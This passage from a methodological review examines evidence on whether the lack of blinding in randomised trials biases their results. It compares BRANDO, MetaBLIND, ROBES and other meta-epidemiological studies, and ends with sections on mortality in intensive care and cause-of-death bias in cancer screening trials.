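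BRANDO put deaths in a separate class. It also created a class for outcomes that are easy to record but open to influence. This class included withdrawals, which Wood and colleagues had treated as subjective, as well as hospital admissions and caesarean sections. It was too small to analyse separately, so Savović and colleagues merged it with the other objective outcomes.

| Outcome | Meta-analyses (trials) | ROR for lack of double blinding | ROR adjusted for flaws in randomisation |
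|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 104 (1,057) | 0.87 (0.79 to 0.96) | 0.86 (0.73 to 0.98) |
| Death from any cause | 25 (245) | 0.92 (0.80 to 1.04) | 1.07 (0.78 to 1.48) |
| Other objective | 28 (282) | 0.93 (0.74 to 1.18) | 0.91 (0.64 to 1.33) |
| Subjective | 51 (530) | 0.78 (0.65 to 0.92) | 0.77 (0.61 to 0.93) |

The intervals here are 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals. The trial counts are for the unadjusted figures. Fewer trials (592) had the information needed for the adjusted figures.

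Savović and colleagues concluded that the bias was greatest for subjective outcomes. This is true of the point estimates, but the evidence for a difference is weaker than it was in 2008. The unadjusted ROR for subjective outcomes hardly changed, while the ROR for deaths fell from 1.04 to 0.92. If the credible intervals are treated as ordinary confidence intervals, the ROR for subjective outcomes is 0.85 times the one for deaths, with an interval from 0.68 to 1.05. Pooling deaths with the other objective outcomes gives the same ratio, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.04 and a P value of about 0.11.

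This calculation is rough, and a P value of 0.11 is not evidence that the rule is wrong. But the enlarged analysis compared blinding in over 300 more trials, and if the contrast found in 2008 had been about the right size, the additional data should have made it clearer. The results for objective outcomes have also become less reassuring. BRANDO's intervals are compatible with an average exaggeration of 20% for deaths and 26% for other objective outcomes.

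### How much the bias varies from trial to trial

Wood and colleagues had examined only how the bias varies between meta-analyses. In BRANDO, Savović and colleagues also estimated how much it varies between trials in the same meta-analysis. Among unblinded trials, the standard deviation of this variation, on the log scale, was 0.37 (0.19 to 0.53) for subjective outcomes, 0.06 for deaths and 0.08 for other objective outcomes. The average bias also varied between meta-analyses, with a standard deviation of 0.23 for subjective outcomes and 0.06 for deaths.

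For subjective outcomes, this variation matters more than the average. Together the two sources of variation give a standard deviation of about 0.44 around an average of −0.25, the logarithm of 0.78. If the biases follow a bell curve, as the model assumes, 95% of unblinded trials have odds ratios between 0.33 and 1.83 times what they would have been with blinding, and the lack of blinding makes the treatment look worse in roughly 28% of unblinded trials. For deaths, the same calculation gives a 95% range of 0.78 to 1.09.

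A larger trial doesn't solve this problem, because recruiting more patients reduces random error but not bias. In the model, the variance of an unblinded trial's result can't fall below a minimum, however many patients it recruits. For subjective outcomes, that minimum is about 0.20 on the log scale. A blinded trial in which 30% of patients in each arm have the event reaches the same variance with about 48 patients per arm. On these estimates, an unblinded trial with thousands of patients and a subjective outcome gives no more information about the treatment's effect than a blinded trial with about 100.

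That comparison shouldn't be taken too literally. The extra variation may come from anything that makes unblinded trials differ more from one another, and adjusting for flaws in randomisation reduced the standard deviation between trials to 0.24 (interval 0.02 to 0.45). With the adjusted figures, the equivalent blinded trial would need just under 90 patients per arm. The adjusted standard deviation for deaths is 0.09 (interval 0.01 to 0.44), so even the claim that bias varies more for subjective outcomes is less secure than the unadjusted estimates suggest.

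Still, the variation fits the within-trial reviews, which found that assessors' biases differ and sometimes favour the control. Savović and colleagues recommended that doctors avoid, as far as possible, basing clinical decisions on trials that cannot be blinded and have subjective outcomes. They also suggested that reviewers could give such trials less weight instead of excluding them.

### Whether missing blinding is the cause

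The main objection to all these comparisons is that unblinded trials are often weaker in other ways. Trialists who prepare identical placebos probably also take more care over randomisation, follow-up and analysis. In *Empirical evidence on sources of bias in randomised controlled trials*, a talk on the BRANDO results, Sterne sorted 1,171 trials by how they generated the random sequence, whether they concealed the assignments, and whether they were double blind. Among trials with adequate concealment, 71% were double blind, compared with 40% of the rest. Only 60 trials met the standard on all three features, and 453 fell short on all of them. Anyone who analyses blinding alone may therefore mistake the effects of other flaws for the effect of not blinding.

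The results for allocation concealment strengthen this objection. If a recruiting doctor steers healthier patients into the drug arm, those patients should report less pain and die less often, so poor concealment should bias subjective and objective outcomes alike. Yet Wood and colleagues found RORs of 0.69 for subjective outcomes, 0.91 for objective outcomes and 1.01 for deaths, a variation they called unexpected.

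The anomaly is about as large as the finding on blinding. The same calculation applied to the concealment figures gives an ROR for subjective outcomes that is 0.76 times the ROR for objective outcomes (0.62 to 0.93), compared with 0.74 (0.59 to 0.93) for blinding. The effect of poor concealment should not depend on the type of outcome. If the method produces this pattern for concealment, the same pattern for blinding could have the same unknown source.

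Wood and colleagues offered an explanation consistent with the rule. Poor concealment may be a sign of problems later in the trial, especially biased assessment of outcomes. Staff who don't keep the list of assignments secure are unlikely to keep assessors blinded, even in a trial reported as "double blind". The apparent effect of concealment would then be partly an effect of failed blinding, so we would expect it to be larger for subjective outcomes.

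Selective reporting is another possible explanation, and it is less favourable to the rule. A trial of a treatment for pain may use several questionnaires at several time points, and careless or partisan trialists can publish whichever result looks best. This is much harder to do with a count of deaths. Selective reporting would therefore inflate the results of weak trials mainly when the outcomes are subjective, even if knowledge of the treatment had influenced no patient or assessor. Wood and colleagues did not account for selective reporting and acknowledged that it could confound their results.

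The usual reply to the objection is to adjust for the other flaws. When Wood and colleagues put blinding and concealment into the same model, the ROR for lack of blinding in trials with subjective outcomes moved only from 0.75 to 0.77 (0.65 to 0.91). The ROR for concealment moved from 0.69 to 0.75 (0.63 to 0.88). BRANDO also adjusted for how the random sequence was generated, and its ROR for lack of blinding was again 0.77 for subjective outcomes. So the recorded flaws in randomisation don't explain why unblinded trials with subjective outcomes report larger benefits.

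But the adjustment didn't remove the anomaly either. In BRANDO's adjusted analysis, the ROR for poor concealment was 0.82 (0.70 to 0.94) for subjective outcomes and 1.03 (0.82 to 1.31) for deaths. Failed blinding may make concealment seem to matter more for subjective outcomes, in which case the recorded data on blinding are too crude to capture it. The cause may instead be something the models didn't include, such as selective reporting. Either way, the adjusted figures for blinding may still be partly confounded.

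Restricting the analysis to trials with adequate concealment avoids this flaw. Wood and colleagues did this, but only 60 trials were left. The ROR for lack of blinding was 1.03 (0.92 to 1.16) for objective outcomes and 0.80 (0.49 to 1.31) for subjective ones. The subjective estimate is close to the main result, but it comes from 18 trials and is compatible with a large bias in either direction.

The within-trial reviews also found that missing blinding biases subjective outcomes, and they compared blinded and unblinded assessments of the same patients, so that conclusion doesn't depend on the comparisons across trials alone. Confounding is a bigger problem for the claim that objective outcomes are safe from this bias, which has no comparable support, and for any estimate of how much the bias differs between the two kinds of outcome.

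### How far the pattern recurs

Page and colleagues reviewed 24 meta-epidemiological studies, but for double blinding across all outcomes they could pool only two, BRANDO and a smaller one, which gave a ROR of 0.92 (0.74 to 1.14). Their estimate for subjective outcomes, 0.77 (0.61 to 0.93), is BRANDO's adjusted estimate. People who cite Wood and colleagues, BRANDO and this review as three sources for the rule are therefore largely citing the same trials three times.

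Page and colleagues also pooled four studies that compared trials with and without blinded assessors and found no average bias (ROR 1.01, 0.90 to 1.13). These studies mixed objective and subjective outcomes, which would dilute any bias, so the result doesn't contradict the within-trial reviews.

A later review, *Trial-level characteristics associate with treatment effect estimates*, searched the literature up to August 2020 and counted how often such studies had found a significant link between poor blinding and larger effects. For yes-or-no outcomes, 5 of 15 studies found a link overall, and 4 of 5 found one for subjective outcomes. Outcomes measured on scales did not show this pattern, as 2 of 4 studies found a link overall and 1 of 3 found one for subjective outcomes. These counts ignore the size of the effects, but they suggest that the rule has been easier to confirm for yes-or-no outcomes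 than for outcomes measured on scales.

The gap between subjective and objective outcomes also varies by medical field. In *Empirical evidence of study design biases in nutrition randomised controlled trials*, Stadelmaier, Roux and colleagues (2022) examined 927 nutrition trials and found that those without clearly blinded assessors exaggerated benefits. The ratio of risk ratios was 0.74 (0.59 to 0.93) for mostly subjective outcomes and 0.83 (0.64 to 1.08) for deaths, and the difference between the two is well within the range of chance. In *What is the influence of randomisation sequence generation and allocation concealment*, Armijo-Olivo, Saltaji and colleagues (2015) studied physical therapy trials and found that the effects of these two features did not vary significantly with the type of outcome, though they did not test blinding. *Quantifying Bias in Randomized Controlled Trials in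 Child Health* reports no notable differences between stronger and weaker trials for either kind of outcome.

Even within BRANDO, the differences between fields don't fit the rule. The RORs for flaws in trial design were further from 1 than average in pregnancy and childbirth, where many outcomes are objective, and closer to 1 in mental health, where outcomes are typically ratings of symptoms. Comparisons between fields are even more open to confounding than comparisons between trials, but if subjectivity were the main influence on bias, the bias should have been most visible in mental health.

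## The MetaBLIND study, which found no average effect

Most earlier meta-epidemiological studies compared trials reported as double blind with all other trials, so they could not show whose knowledge of the treatment mattered. Moustgaard and colleagues designed MetaBLIND to separate the effects of blinding patients, carers and outcome assessors. They expected it to support the usual advice to blind trials wherever possible. Instead, the unblinded trials gave almost the same results on average as the blinded ones, and researchers still disagree about what that means.

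### How MetaBLIND compared the trials

The researchers screened all 1,042 reviews that Cochrane published or updated between February 2013 and February 2014. Cochrane's reviewers rate each trial's risk of bias, and the MetaBLIND team used these ratings to pick 289 meta-analyses that seemed to mix blinded and unblinded trials. Two researchers then read each trial's publications to work out who had been unaware of the treatment, and found that 100 of the 289 meta-analyses contained no usable contrast in blinding. The team also dropped 28 meta-analyses in which it was unclear which treatment was experimental, because a bias towards new treatments can't be measured without knowing which treatment is new. After further exclusions, 142 meta-analyses with 1,153 trials remained.

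MetaBLIND was also the first study of this kind to ask trialists about blinding instead of relying entirely on their publications. The team wrote to trialists from only 54 trials and got 28 replies, which reduced the share of trials with unclear blinding from 8% to 6%. Where a report didn't describe blinding explicitly, the researchers assumed that a placebo-controlled drug trial reported as double blind had blinded its patients, carers and assessors, and that a trial whose report mentioned neither placebo nor blinding had blinded nobody. These assumptions are sensible, but some "double blind" trials do not blind all three groups.

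MetaBLIND had five main analyses, all planned in advance and restricted to outcomes that trialists had measured in the hope of finding a benefit. The table also includes two additional analyses, one by degree of subjectivity and one of objective outcomes. All intervals are 95% credible.

| Who lacked blinding | Type of outcome | Meta-analyses (trials) | ROR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Reported by patients | 18 (132) | 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) |
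| Patients | Reported by blinded observers | 14 (95) | 0.98 (0.69 to 1.39) |
| Carers | Carers' decisions, such as readmission | 29 (173) | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.19) |
| Carers | Reported by blinded observers or patients | 13 (91) | 0.97 (0.64 to 1.45) |
| Assessors | Subjective, all | 46 (397) | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |
| Assessors | Low subjectivity | 15 (155) | 0.94 (0.71 to 1.21) |
| Assessors | Moderate subjectivity | 23 (165) | 1.05 (0.83 to 1.38) |
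| Assessors | High subjectivity | 8 (77) | 1.10 (0.75 to 1.63) |
| Assessors | Objective | – | 0.94 (0.61 to 1.26) |

Of the five main results, the one for assessors is the most precise and draws on the most trials. The result for patients' own reports is fragile. Only 33 of its 132 trials had blinded patients, and when the researchers left out the trials with unclear blinding, the ROR moved from 0.91 to 1.10, which changed a small bias in favour of treatment into a small bias against it. The result is therefore weak evidence about bias in pain scores or questionnaires.

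### Whether the kind of outcome made a difference

In MetaBLIND, the ROR rose from 0.94 to 1.10 as outcomes became more subjective, whereas the rule of thumb implies it should fall. But chance could easily explain the trend. Dividing the ROR for highly subjective outcomes by the ROR for outcomes of low subjectivity gives 1.17, with a rough 95% interval from 0.73 to 1.87. The same calculation for all subjective outcomes against objective ones gives 1.07 (0.72 to 1.60). That interval includes the equivalent figures from the earlier studies, 0.74 in Wood and colleagues' data and 0.85 in BRANDO. So MetaBLIND doesn't show that outcome type is irrelevant. It had too few data on objective outcomes for that, partly because the researchers expected blinding to make little difference to them and concentrated on the others.

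MetaBLIND and the earlier work conflict more clearly on whether subjective outcomes show any bias. BRANDO's ROR for lack of double blinding was 0.78 for subjective outcomes. When Moustgaard and colleagues also compared trials by whether they were reported as double blind, the ROR for subjective outcomes reported by observers was 1.11 (0.86 to 1.44). If both studies were estimating the same thing, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. BRANDO's subjective outcomes also included patients' reports, for which MetaBLIND's ROR was 0.89 (0.57 to 1.40), but combining the two MetaBLIND estimates narrows the gap only slightly.

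The ROBES study had already raised doubts about whether bias from lack of blinding depends on outcome type, although it did find a bias. Its report, *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* (Savović, Turner and colleagues, 2017), used Cochrane reviewers' risk-of-bias ratings of 2,443 trials. The analysis of blinding covered 1,678 trials in 144 meta-analyses. Trials with a high or unclear risk of bias from lack of blinding exaggerated the odds ratio by 13% on average (ROR 0.87, 0.80 to 0.93). The bias was the same for subjective outcomes (0.83, 0.73 to 0.93) as for deaths (0.83, 0.72 to 0.97), and smaller for other objective outcomes (0.94, 0.81 to 1.10).

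Dividing the ROR for subjective outcomes by the ROR for deaths gives 1.00, with an interval from about 0.83 to 1.21. This estimate is much more precise than any from MetaBLIND on this question, and it is hard to reconcile with a contrast as large as the one found in 2008.

However, a risk-of-bias rating is a reviewer's judgement, which may not match who was actually blinded. A reviewer who believes that nobody can misjudge a death may rate an open-label trial as low risk when the outcome is death. The high-risk trials would then be those the reviewer distrusted for other reasons, which might partly explain the ROR of 0.83 for deaths. Adjusting for the reviewers' ratings of randomisation and missing data moved the ROR for deaths to 0.87 (0.73 to 1.03), while the ROR for subjective outcomes hardly changed, at 0.84 (0.75 to 0.95). Savović and colleagues also point out that many reviewers with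 different levels of training made these ratings, and that inconsistent ratings would make any real bias look smaller.

### The result for harms

The lowest ROR in MetaBLIND, 0.64 (0.38 to 1.04), comes from outcomes that trialists measured because they feared the treatment might cause them, such as allergic reactions. The ROR compares trials not reported as double blind with those that were. In MetaBLIND, an odds ratio below 1 always favours the treatment, which for a harm means that fewer patients on the treatment suffer it. An ROR of 0.64 therefore means that unblinded trials made treatments look safer than double-blind trials did.

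Suppose a drug doubles the odds of a rash in blinded trials. An ROR of 0.64 would reduce the odds ratio in unblinded trials from 2.0 to 1.28, making the drug look much less harmful. At the lower end of the interval, the odds ratio would be 0.76, and the drug would seem to prevent rashes. At the upper end, it would be 2.08, and blinding would make no practical difference.

The estimate comes from 20 meta-analyses with 139 trials. If lack of blinding had no effect on harms, a result at least this far from 1 would arise by chance about 8% of the time. This was one of many secondary analyses, so one such result is not surprising. The opposite direction was also plausible, because patients who know they are taking a new drug might look out for side effects and report more of them, which would push the ROR above 1.

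*Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a later study, gives the finding some support. It started with 10,069 trials and compared blinded with unblinded ones only where they tested the same form and daily dose of a drug against the same kind of control. The ROR was 0.68 (0.53 to 0.88) where patients were not blinded, and also 0.68 where carers were not blinded. Lack of blinding among outcome assessors made no difference (1.00, 0.94 to 1.07).

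Strict matching left only 82 trials for the analysis of patients, and 26 of those were unblinded. The analysis of carers used 81 trials, probably many of the same ones, so the two figures of 0.68 shouldn't count as separate findings. The unblinded trials were also older on average. Still, the agreement with MetaBLIND makes it more plausible that open-label trials understate harms.

The type of outcome again made little difference. The ROR for unblinded patients was 0.69 for objective harms and 0.66 for subjective ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that performance bias explains this. A patient who knows she is on the drug may stop taking it or switch to something else, and a carer who knows may add another treatment. Either could change how many harms really occur, even if they are recorded objectively.

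### The case that blinding matters less than doctors believe

The BMJ published MetaBLIND in January 2020. That same week, the journal's editor wrote in *Blinding may be unnecessary, but please divest* (Godlee, 2020) that the study cast doubt on the benefits of blinding. This reading has more support than just the lack of a significant result.

As in the earlier collections, the trials with blinded assessors tended to be better in other ways. Their odds of adequately concealing treatment allocation were three times as high, and their odds of having complete outcome data twice as high. Such confounding should make unblinded trials exaggerate benefits, yet the ROR for assessors was 1.01 before any adjustment. Adjusting separately for concealment, missing data, trial size and blinding of patients left it between 1.02 and 1.04. If the usual confounding was present, the correct figure should be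 slightly above the raw one, which makes a bias in favour of treatment even less likely.

The same data also showed some sign of bias from poor allocation concealment, a flaw that researchers already believed to matter. For subjective outcomes reported by observers, trials with poor or unclear allocation concealment had an ROR of 0.88 (0.76 to 1.02), not far from the estimates in other collections. The interval just includes 1, so this is only weak evidence that the data set was not simply too noisy to show anything. Smaller meta-epidemiological studies had also found little effect of blinding when they looked at patients, carers or assessors separately. A study of oral health trials was a partial exception, with some evidence that blinding patients had a moderate effect.

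If blinding brings little benefit on average, its drawbacks become harder to justify. *Fool's gold?* (Anand, Norrie and colleagues, 2020), an analysis that the BMJ published alongside MetaBLIND, describes several. Some patients refuse to join a trial in which they might get a placebo, and others drop out when they suspect they are taking one. Matching a drug's taste, smell and colour costs money that could pay for more patients or better-trained staff. Blinding can also be dangerous. In a trial of a treatment for severe bleeding after childbirth, doctors had to wait 15 minutes after the trial treatment before giving any new one, only to preserve the blinding.

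They also argue that a blinded trial may predict the results of ordinary use less well than an open one. Someone choosing between two acne creams in a pharmacy will know which brand she has bought, and her opinion of the brand may affect how regularly she uses it. Blinding removes that influence. On this view, some of what researchers call performance bias is part of the treatment's effect in ordinary use.

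Anand and colleagues recommend that trials with unblinded patients and doctors still blind the people who assess outcomes, or use objective outcomes such as death if they can't. They accept the evidence that lack of blinding can exaggerate effects, but object to treating double blinding as compulsory. Yet the most precise of MetaBLIND's five main results is the one about assessors. Anyone who takes that result at face value should doubt the value of blinded assessment too, which is further than Anand and colleagues go.

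### Whether chance or confounding could hide a real bias

Moustgaard and colleagues thought they might have found no average effect because blinding matters less than people believed, but also that their method might be unreliable or their estimates too imprecise.

Imprecision explains some of the results well. The interval for patient-reported outcomes runs from 0.61 to 1.34, which allows for a bias much larger than BRANDO's. But imprecision doesn't explain the result on assessors well, because that interval goes no lower than 0.86. In the largest collection of within-trial comparisons, the ROR for unblinded assessors had been 0.71 (0.55 to 0.92). If the two methods measured the same bias, their estimates would differ this much by chance only about 2% of the time.

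Misclassification, which makes the two groups look more alike, may account for part of the gap, but the errors would have to be very common. If the true ROR were 0.71 and the researchers mislabelled 20% of the trials in each group, the expected ROR would be about 0.81, still outside MetaBLIND's interval. They would have to mislabel about 28% of each group to bring it up to 0.86. Blinding that failed during a trial would have a similar effect and could add to that of misclassification. Even so, both problems only pull an ROR towards 1, so they can't easily explain a central estimate of 1.01 on their own.

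Confounding could also help hide an effect of blinding if it worked in the opposite direction from usual. Moustgaard and colleagues give the example of pragmatic trials, which imitate ordinary practice by accepting a wide range of patients, including those who take their tablets irregularly. These trials may find smaller benefits than tightly controlled ones, and they are probably less likely to use blinding. Biased assessment might then inflate the unblinded trials' results while irregular treatment deflates them, leaving an ROR near 1. Selective publication could have the same effect if disappointing blinded trials are more likely to stay unpublished than disappointing unblinded ones. MetaBLIND did not adjust for either possibility, and it had too few data to adjust for several factors at once.

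MetaBLIND was also limited to meta-analyses that contained both blinded and unblinded trials. Where trialists think blinding is essential, they may blind every trial, so the comparison may leave out the outcomes most open to bias. Reviewers may also be more willing to pool blinded and unblinded trials when the results look similar, which would select for an ROR close to 1.

These explanations are plausible, but they are mostly conjectures. Nobody has shown that pragmatic trials or unpublished results cancelled a bias in the MetaBLIND data. The reason to take the explanations seriously comes from trials outside MetaBLIND, in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same patients and reached different results.

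### Whether biases in opposite directions cancel out

An average ROR of 1 could also result from large biases that cancel out. Unblinded assessors don't always favour the new treatment, as the trial of tablets for a viral eye infection showed. If enthusiasts inflate the benefit in half of unblinded trials and sceptics deflate it by the same amount in the other half, the average will show no bias even though every trial's result is biased.

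ROBES best supports this idea. For subjective outcomes, the standard deviation of the bias on the log scale was 0.22 (0.04 to 0.36) between trials in the same meta-analysis and 0.19 (0.03 to 0.34) between meta-analyses. For deaths, both figures were 0.06. If the biases follow a bell curve, 95% of unblinded trials with subjective outcomes would have odds ratios between 0.47 and 1.47 times what they should be. In about a quarter of all such trials, the lack of blinding would make the treatment look worse. BRANDO's figures give almost the same proportion. ROBES reproduced BRANDO's finding that bias is less predictable for subjective outcomes, but not the difference in average bias.

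In MetaBLIND, the equivalent standard deviations for unblinded assessors were 0.05 and 0.09. If these estimates are right, 95% of unblinded trials would report between 0.83 and 1.24 times the correct odds ratio, a modest spread. But the estimates are so imprecise that the upper ends of their intervals would allow a range from 0.48 to 2.13. MetaBLIND therefore neither supports nor rules out large biases that cancel out on average.

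The standard model these studies use to measure the spread assumes that unblinded trials vary at least as much as blinded ones, so it can detect extra variation but never less. When Moustgaard and colleagues used a newer model without that assumption, the blinded trials appeared to vary more, if anything, though the estimate was again very uncertain. Other researchers had applied the newer model to the ROBES data on allocation concealment, and an apparent increase in variation among the flawed trials became a decrease. BRANDO and ROBES both relied on the standard model, so the extra variation they found for unblinded subjective outcomes is less secure than their agreement suggests.

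If the biases do vary widely, a reassuring average is little help to someone reading a single trial. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, the 2023 review by Pitre and colleagues, compares this to the problem with non-randomised studies. These often agree with randomised trials, but doctors still trust them less because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will mislead.

### Why the two study designs disagree

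Pitre and colleagues gathered 47 studies of blinding, most of which compared different trials, and pooled the results separately for each study design. The results below are for unblinded assessors and yes-or-no outcomes.

| Comparison | Studies | Trials | ROR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within trials | 3 | 83 | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |
| Between trials | 12 | 1,579 | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |
| Between trials, adjusted | 1 | 397 | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22) |

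In the review's table, comparisons between trials give an ROR of 0.82, a bias of 18%, while the estimate adjusted for confounding is 1.04. The estimate changes almost entirely because 11 of the 12 studies drop out. The remaining study has 46 meta-analyses and 397 trials, exactly the counts in MetaBLIND's analysis of assessors, where the ROR was already 1.01 before adjustment. Adjustment itself therefore had little effect, and the table doesn't show that confounding explains the bias found in the earlier studies. The review's adjusted estimates for patients and carers also rest on one study each, with counts that match MetaBLIND's.

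Without the adjusted row, the between-trial and within-trial comparisons agree quite well. MetaBLIND is the exception among the between-trial comparisons, so the disagreement is due less to design than it first appears. The within-trial figure of 0.86 is also much closer to 1 than the 0.64 that Hróbjartsson and colleagues first reported. One of the three studies behind the 0.86 figure covers early-stage cancer trials, in which local doctors and blinded central reviewers each judged whether tumours had responded to treatment.

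In cancer research, even comparisons of assessors within the same trial don't always find bias. According to *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs*, two earlier studies of the time until a cancer progressed found no apparent difference between local and central assessments. Of three studies of tumour response, one found that local doctors overestimated it and two found no evidence that they did. Hope may influence the reading of a tumour scan less than it influences the assessment of an interview or a healing wound, or cancer doctors may be more careful.

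Much of the remaining difference may be due to the kinds of trial that each design covers. Most trials in the first within-trial review tested surgery or another procedure, and 30 of the 43 outcomes in the later collection were highly subjective. In MetaBLIND's analysis of assessors, only one of the 46 meta-analyses concerned surgery and more than half concerned drugs. Eleven used measurements such as blood pressure, lung function or a baby's weight, and only eight had highly subjective outcomes. Those eight gave an ROR of 1.10, with an interval so wide that the difference from the within-trial figure of 0.71 could plausibly be due to chance (P about 0.07). The two bodies of evidence conflict much less when only similar outcomes are compared, though that is partly because so few data remain.

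In *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024) reached a firmer conclusion from 41 studies, seven of them within-trial comparisons. They put the ROR for unblinded assessors of subjective outcomes at 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) and rated the evidence as high certainty. Pitre and colleagues had rated the within-trial evidence on assessors as moderate, partly because they asked whether the bias was at least 10%, and their interval of 0.81 to 0.92 does not quite exclude a smaller one. They acknowledged that their ratings would have been higher if they had asked only whether there was any bias.

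For outcomes that patients report themselves, Wang and colleagues give an ROR of 0.36 (0.28 to 0.48) for lack of patient blinding, which is a very large bias. The 0.56 standard deviations from the review of 12 mostly complementary-medicine trials converts to the same ROR, so the figure very probably comes from that review and has the same limitations. MetaBLIND's estimate for patient-reported outcomes, 0.91, comes almost entirely from conventional medicine. For a trial of tablets for high blood pressure, that estimate is probably the better guide, although it is uncertain.

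MetaBLIND has not changed the official advice much. Moustgaard and colleagues recommended that trialists keep blinding where they can, and that reviewers keep treating its absence as a possible source of bias, at least until someone replicates the study. The 2025 CONSORT guidance still gives roughly the old rule of thumb. Pitre and colleagues suggest settling the matter more directly by building small experiments on blinding into ordinary trials. If trialists randomly assigned some patients or assessors to know the treatment, they could measure the bias in the kinds of trial where doctors most need to know it, without having to account for other differences between trials.

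## Deaths and other hard endpoints in unblinded trials

Death from any cause is the standard example of an objective outcome, because a doctor who knows the patient's treatment and one who doesn't would record the same death on the same date. Analysts can still choose whether to report deaths at 28 days or 90, but they can't change which patients had died by then.

Performance bias can still change how many people die, but reviewers often treat this risk as negligible. *Early goal-directed therapy in the management of severe sepsis or septic shock* pooled ten trials of an intensive treatment protocol, none of them double blind, and judged that the lack of blinding was unlikely to influence mortality. About 30% of the patients died, and the staff making decisions about their care could know which arm they were in.

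### How knowing the arm can change who dies

Staff may give extra treatments mainly to one arm. Suppose that 30% of the patients in each arm would die with ordinary care, that the new drug does nothing, and that a rescue treatment prevents one in five of those deaths. Doctors who believe in the new drug give the rescue treatment to half of the control patients, because they feel they have nothing else to offer, and to only a tenth of the patients on the new drug. Mortality is then 27% in the control arm and 29.4% in the drug arm, so a useless drug looks slightly harmful. If the doctors gave the rescue treatment mainly to patients on the new drug, the drug would look beneficial.

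In intensive care, staff also influence when patients die. Many deaths there follow a decision to limit life support, and a doctor who expects the new drug to work may wait a few more days before making that decision. Suppose a trial has 200 patients per arm, and 60 in each arm will die. If doctors postpone five of the deaths in the treated arm from day 26 to day 30, then by day 28 there are 55 deaths in the treated arm and 60 in the control arm, an odds ratio of 0.89. By day 90, both arms have 60 deaths.

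Patients in the control arm may also switch to the new drug, either because the trial's rules allow it or because they get it elsewhere. Switching makes the arms more alike, so it can hide the drug's effect on survival, whether good or bad. Other patients leave the trial when they learn they have been assigned the old treatment. If those who leave would have lived longer than those who stay, the control arm will look worse than it should. Trialists can sometimes find out later whether a missing patient died, but they can't recover a pain score that nobody recorded.

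### Mortality in intensive care trials

In the earlier collections, the average RORs for death were close to 1 (1.04 in Wood and colleagues' data and 0.92 in BRANDO), and MetaBLIND's estimate for objective outcomes was 0.94. These averages cover many kinds of medicine, and in most of them doctors have less control over when a patient dies than in intensive care. *Association Between Lack of Blinding and Mortality Results in Critical Care* (Martin, Trioux and colleagues, 2021) therefore examined intensive care separately, comparing 267 blinded with 200 unblinded trials within 36 meta-analyses, nearly all of drugs. The trials included 116,678 patients.

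The unblinded trials reported larger reductions in mortality, with an ROR of 0.91 (0.84 to 0.99). If 30% of control patients die, a bias of that size would make a useless treatment appear to save about two patients in 100. The ROR was 0.88 (0.79 to 0.99) for deaths in intensive care or within 31 days, and 0.94 (0.83 to 1.10) for deaths over longer periods. We would expect this pattern if doctors were postponing decisions about life support, but a difference this large between the two periods would arise by chance 44% of the time.

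Trial size is a serious rival explanation. The median unblinded trial had 60 patients and the median blinded trial had 96. *Small studies may overestimate the effect sizes in critical care meta-analyses* found, across 317 trials, that small trials in this field tend to report larger benefits. When Martin and colleagues adjusted for sample size, much of the difference disappeared and the rest was no longer statistically significant. This adjustment may remove too much, because small trials may exaggerate benefits partly through poor methods, including a lack of blinding. Nobody can settle the matter from the published reports, because few of them mention end-of-life decisions. Martin and colleagues cite reviews in which only 9% to 18.5% of intensive care trials did.

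Two other studies of intensive care don't resolve the question either. Anthon, Granholm and colleagues (2018), in *No firm evidence that lack of blinding affects estimates of mortality*, covered 269 trials of 22 treatments. At the longest follow-up, blinded and unblinded trials differed significantly for only one treatment. With all treatments combined, the unblinded trials showed larger effects (P=0.09), but the difference was not significant after adjustment for other flaws. *The impact of non-blinding in critical care medicine trials* reported a much clearer difference in 119 trials. In the median unblinded trial, doctors had to treat five patients to prevent one death, compared with seven in the median blinded trial. But according to Martin and colleagues, that study selected trials with statistically significant effects on mortality and compared trials of different treatments. A small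 trial reaches significance only if its effect is large, so the selection could produce some of the gap.

These studies make it plausible that unblinded intensive care trials have a modest bias in their mortality results, but they don't establish it. They give little support to the assumption that a trial needs no blinding if it measures deaths.

### Deaths from a particular cause

Trials of cancer screening usually count deaths from the target cancer instead of all deaths, because this makes it easier to distinguish a benefit from chance. Suppose each arm has 100,000 people, of whom 10,000 die during the trial, 300 of them from the target cancer. If screening prevents 60 of those 300 deaths, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance when only deaths from that cancer are counted, but could easily be due to chance when all 10,000 deaths are counted.

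This gain in precision requires somebody to decide what each person died of, and that decision can be biased. *All‐cause mortality versus cancer‐specific mortality as outcome in cancer screening trials* describes two such biases. In sticky-diagnosis bias, doctors may attribute more deaths to cancer in the screened arm because screening finds more cancers, which makes screening look worse. In slippery-linkage bias, screening or the treatment that follows it causes deaths that doctors record under another heading, such as heart disease. Those deaths are left out of the comparison, which makes screening look better.

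Researchers on CAP, a British trial of screening for prostate cancer, measured how often death certificates were wrong by comparing them with the verdicts of an independent expert committee. According to *Contemporary accuracy of death certificates for coding prostate cancer*, the certificates gave another cause for 9% of the deaths that the committee attributed to prostate cancer. The committee rejected 8% of the deaths that the certificates attributed to prostate cancer. These errors nearly cancel out, since for every 100 prostate cancer deaths by the committee's count, the certificates would show about 99.

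The errors were larger and less balanced for men who died within a year of diagnosis, at 13% and 22%. At those rates, the certificates would show about 112 prostate cancer deaths for every 100 that the committee found. Screening changes how many men are diagnosed and when, so it can change how many die within a year of diagnosis. Errors on death certificates can therefore bias the trial even if the doctors who fill them in don't know which arm each man was in. The committee examined only deaths that might have been due to prostate cancer, so it could have missed other prostate cancer deaths.

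*Standardisation of information submitted to an endpoint committee* explains that if the errors are equally common in both arms, they will at worst make the effect of screening look modestly smaller than it is. CAP therefore used a panel of experts who didn't know which arm each participant was in. But screening can affect the medical records, and this can influence even a blinded panel. In two breast screening trials, in Sweden and New York, blinded reviewers considered the cancer's stage at diagnosis when judging whether it had caused the death. *Verification of the cause of death in the trial of early detection* points out that this practice could favour screening, because screening is meant to change the stage at diagnosis.

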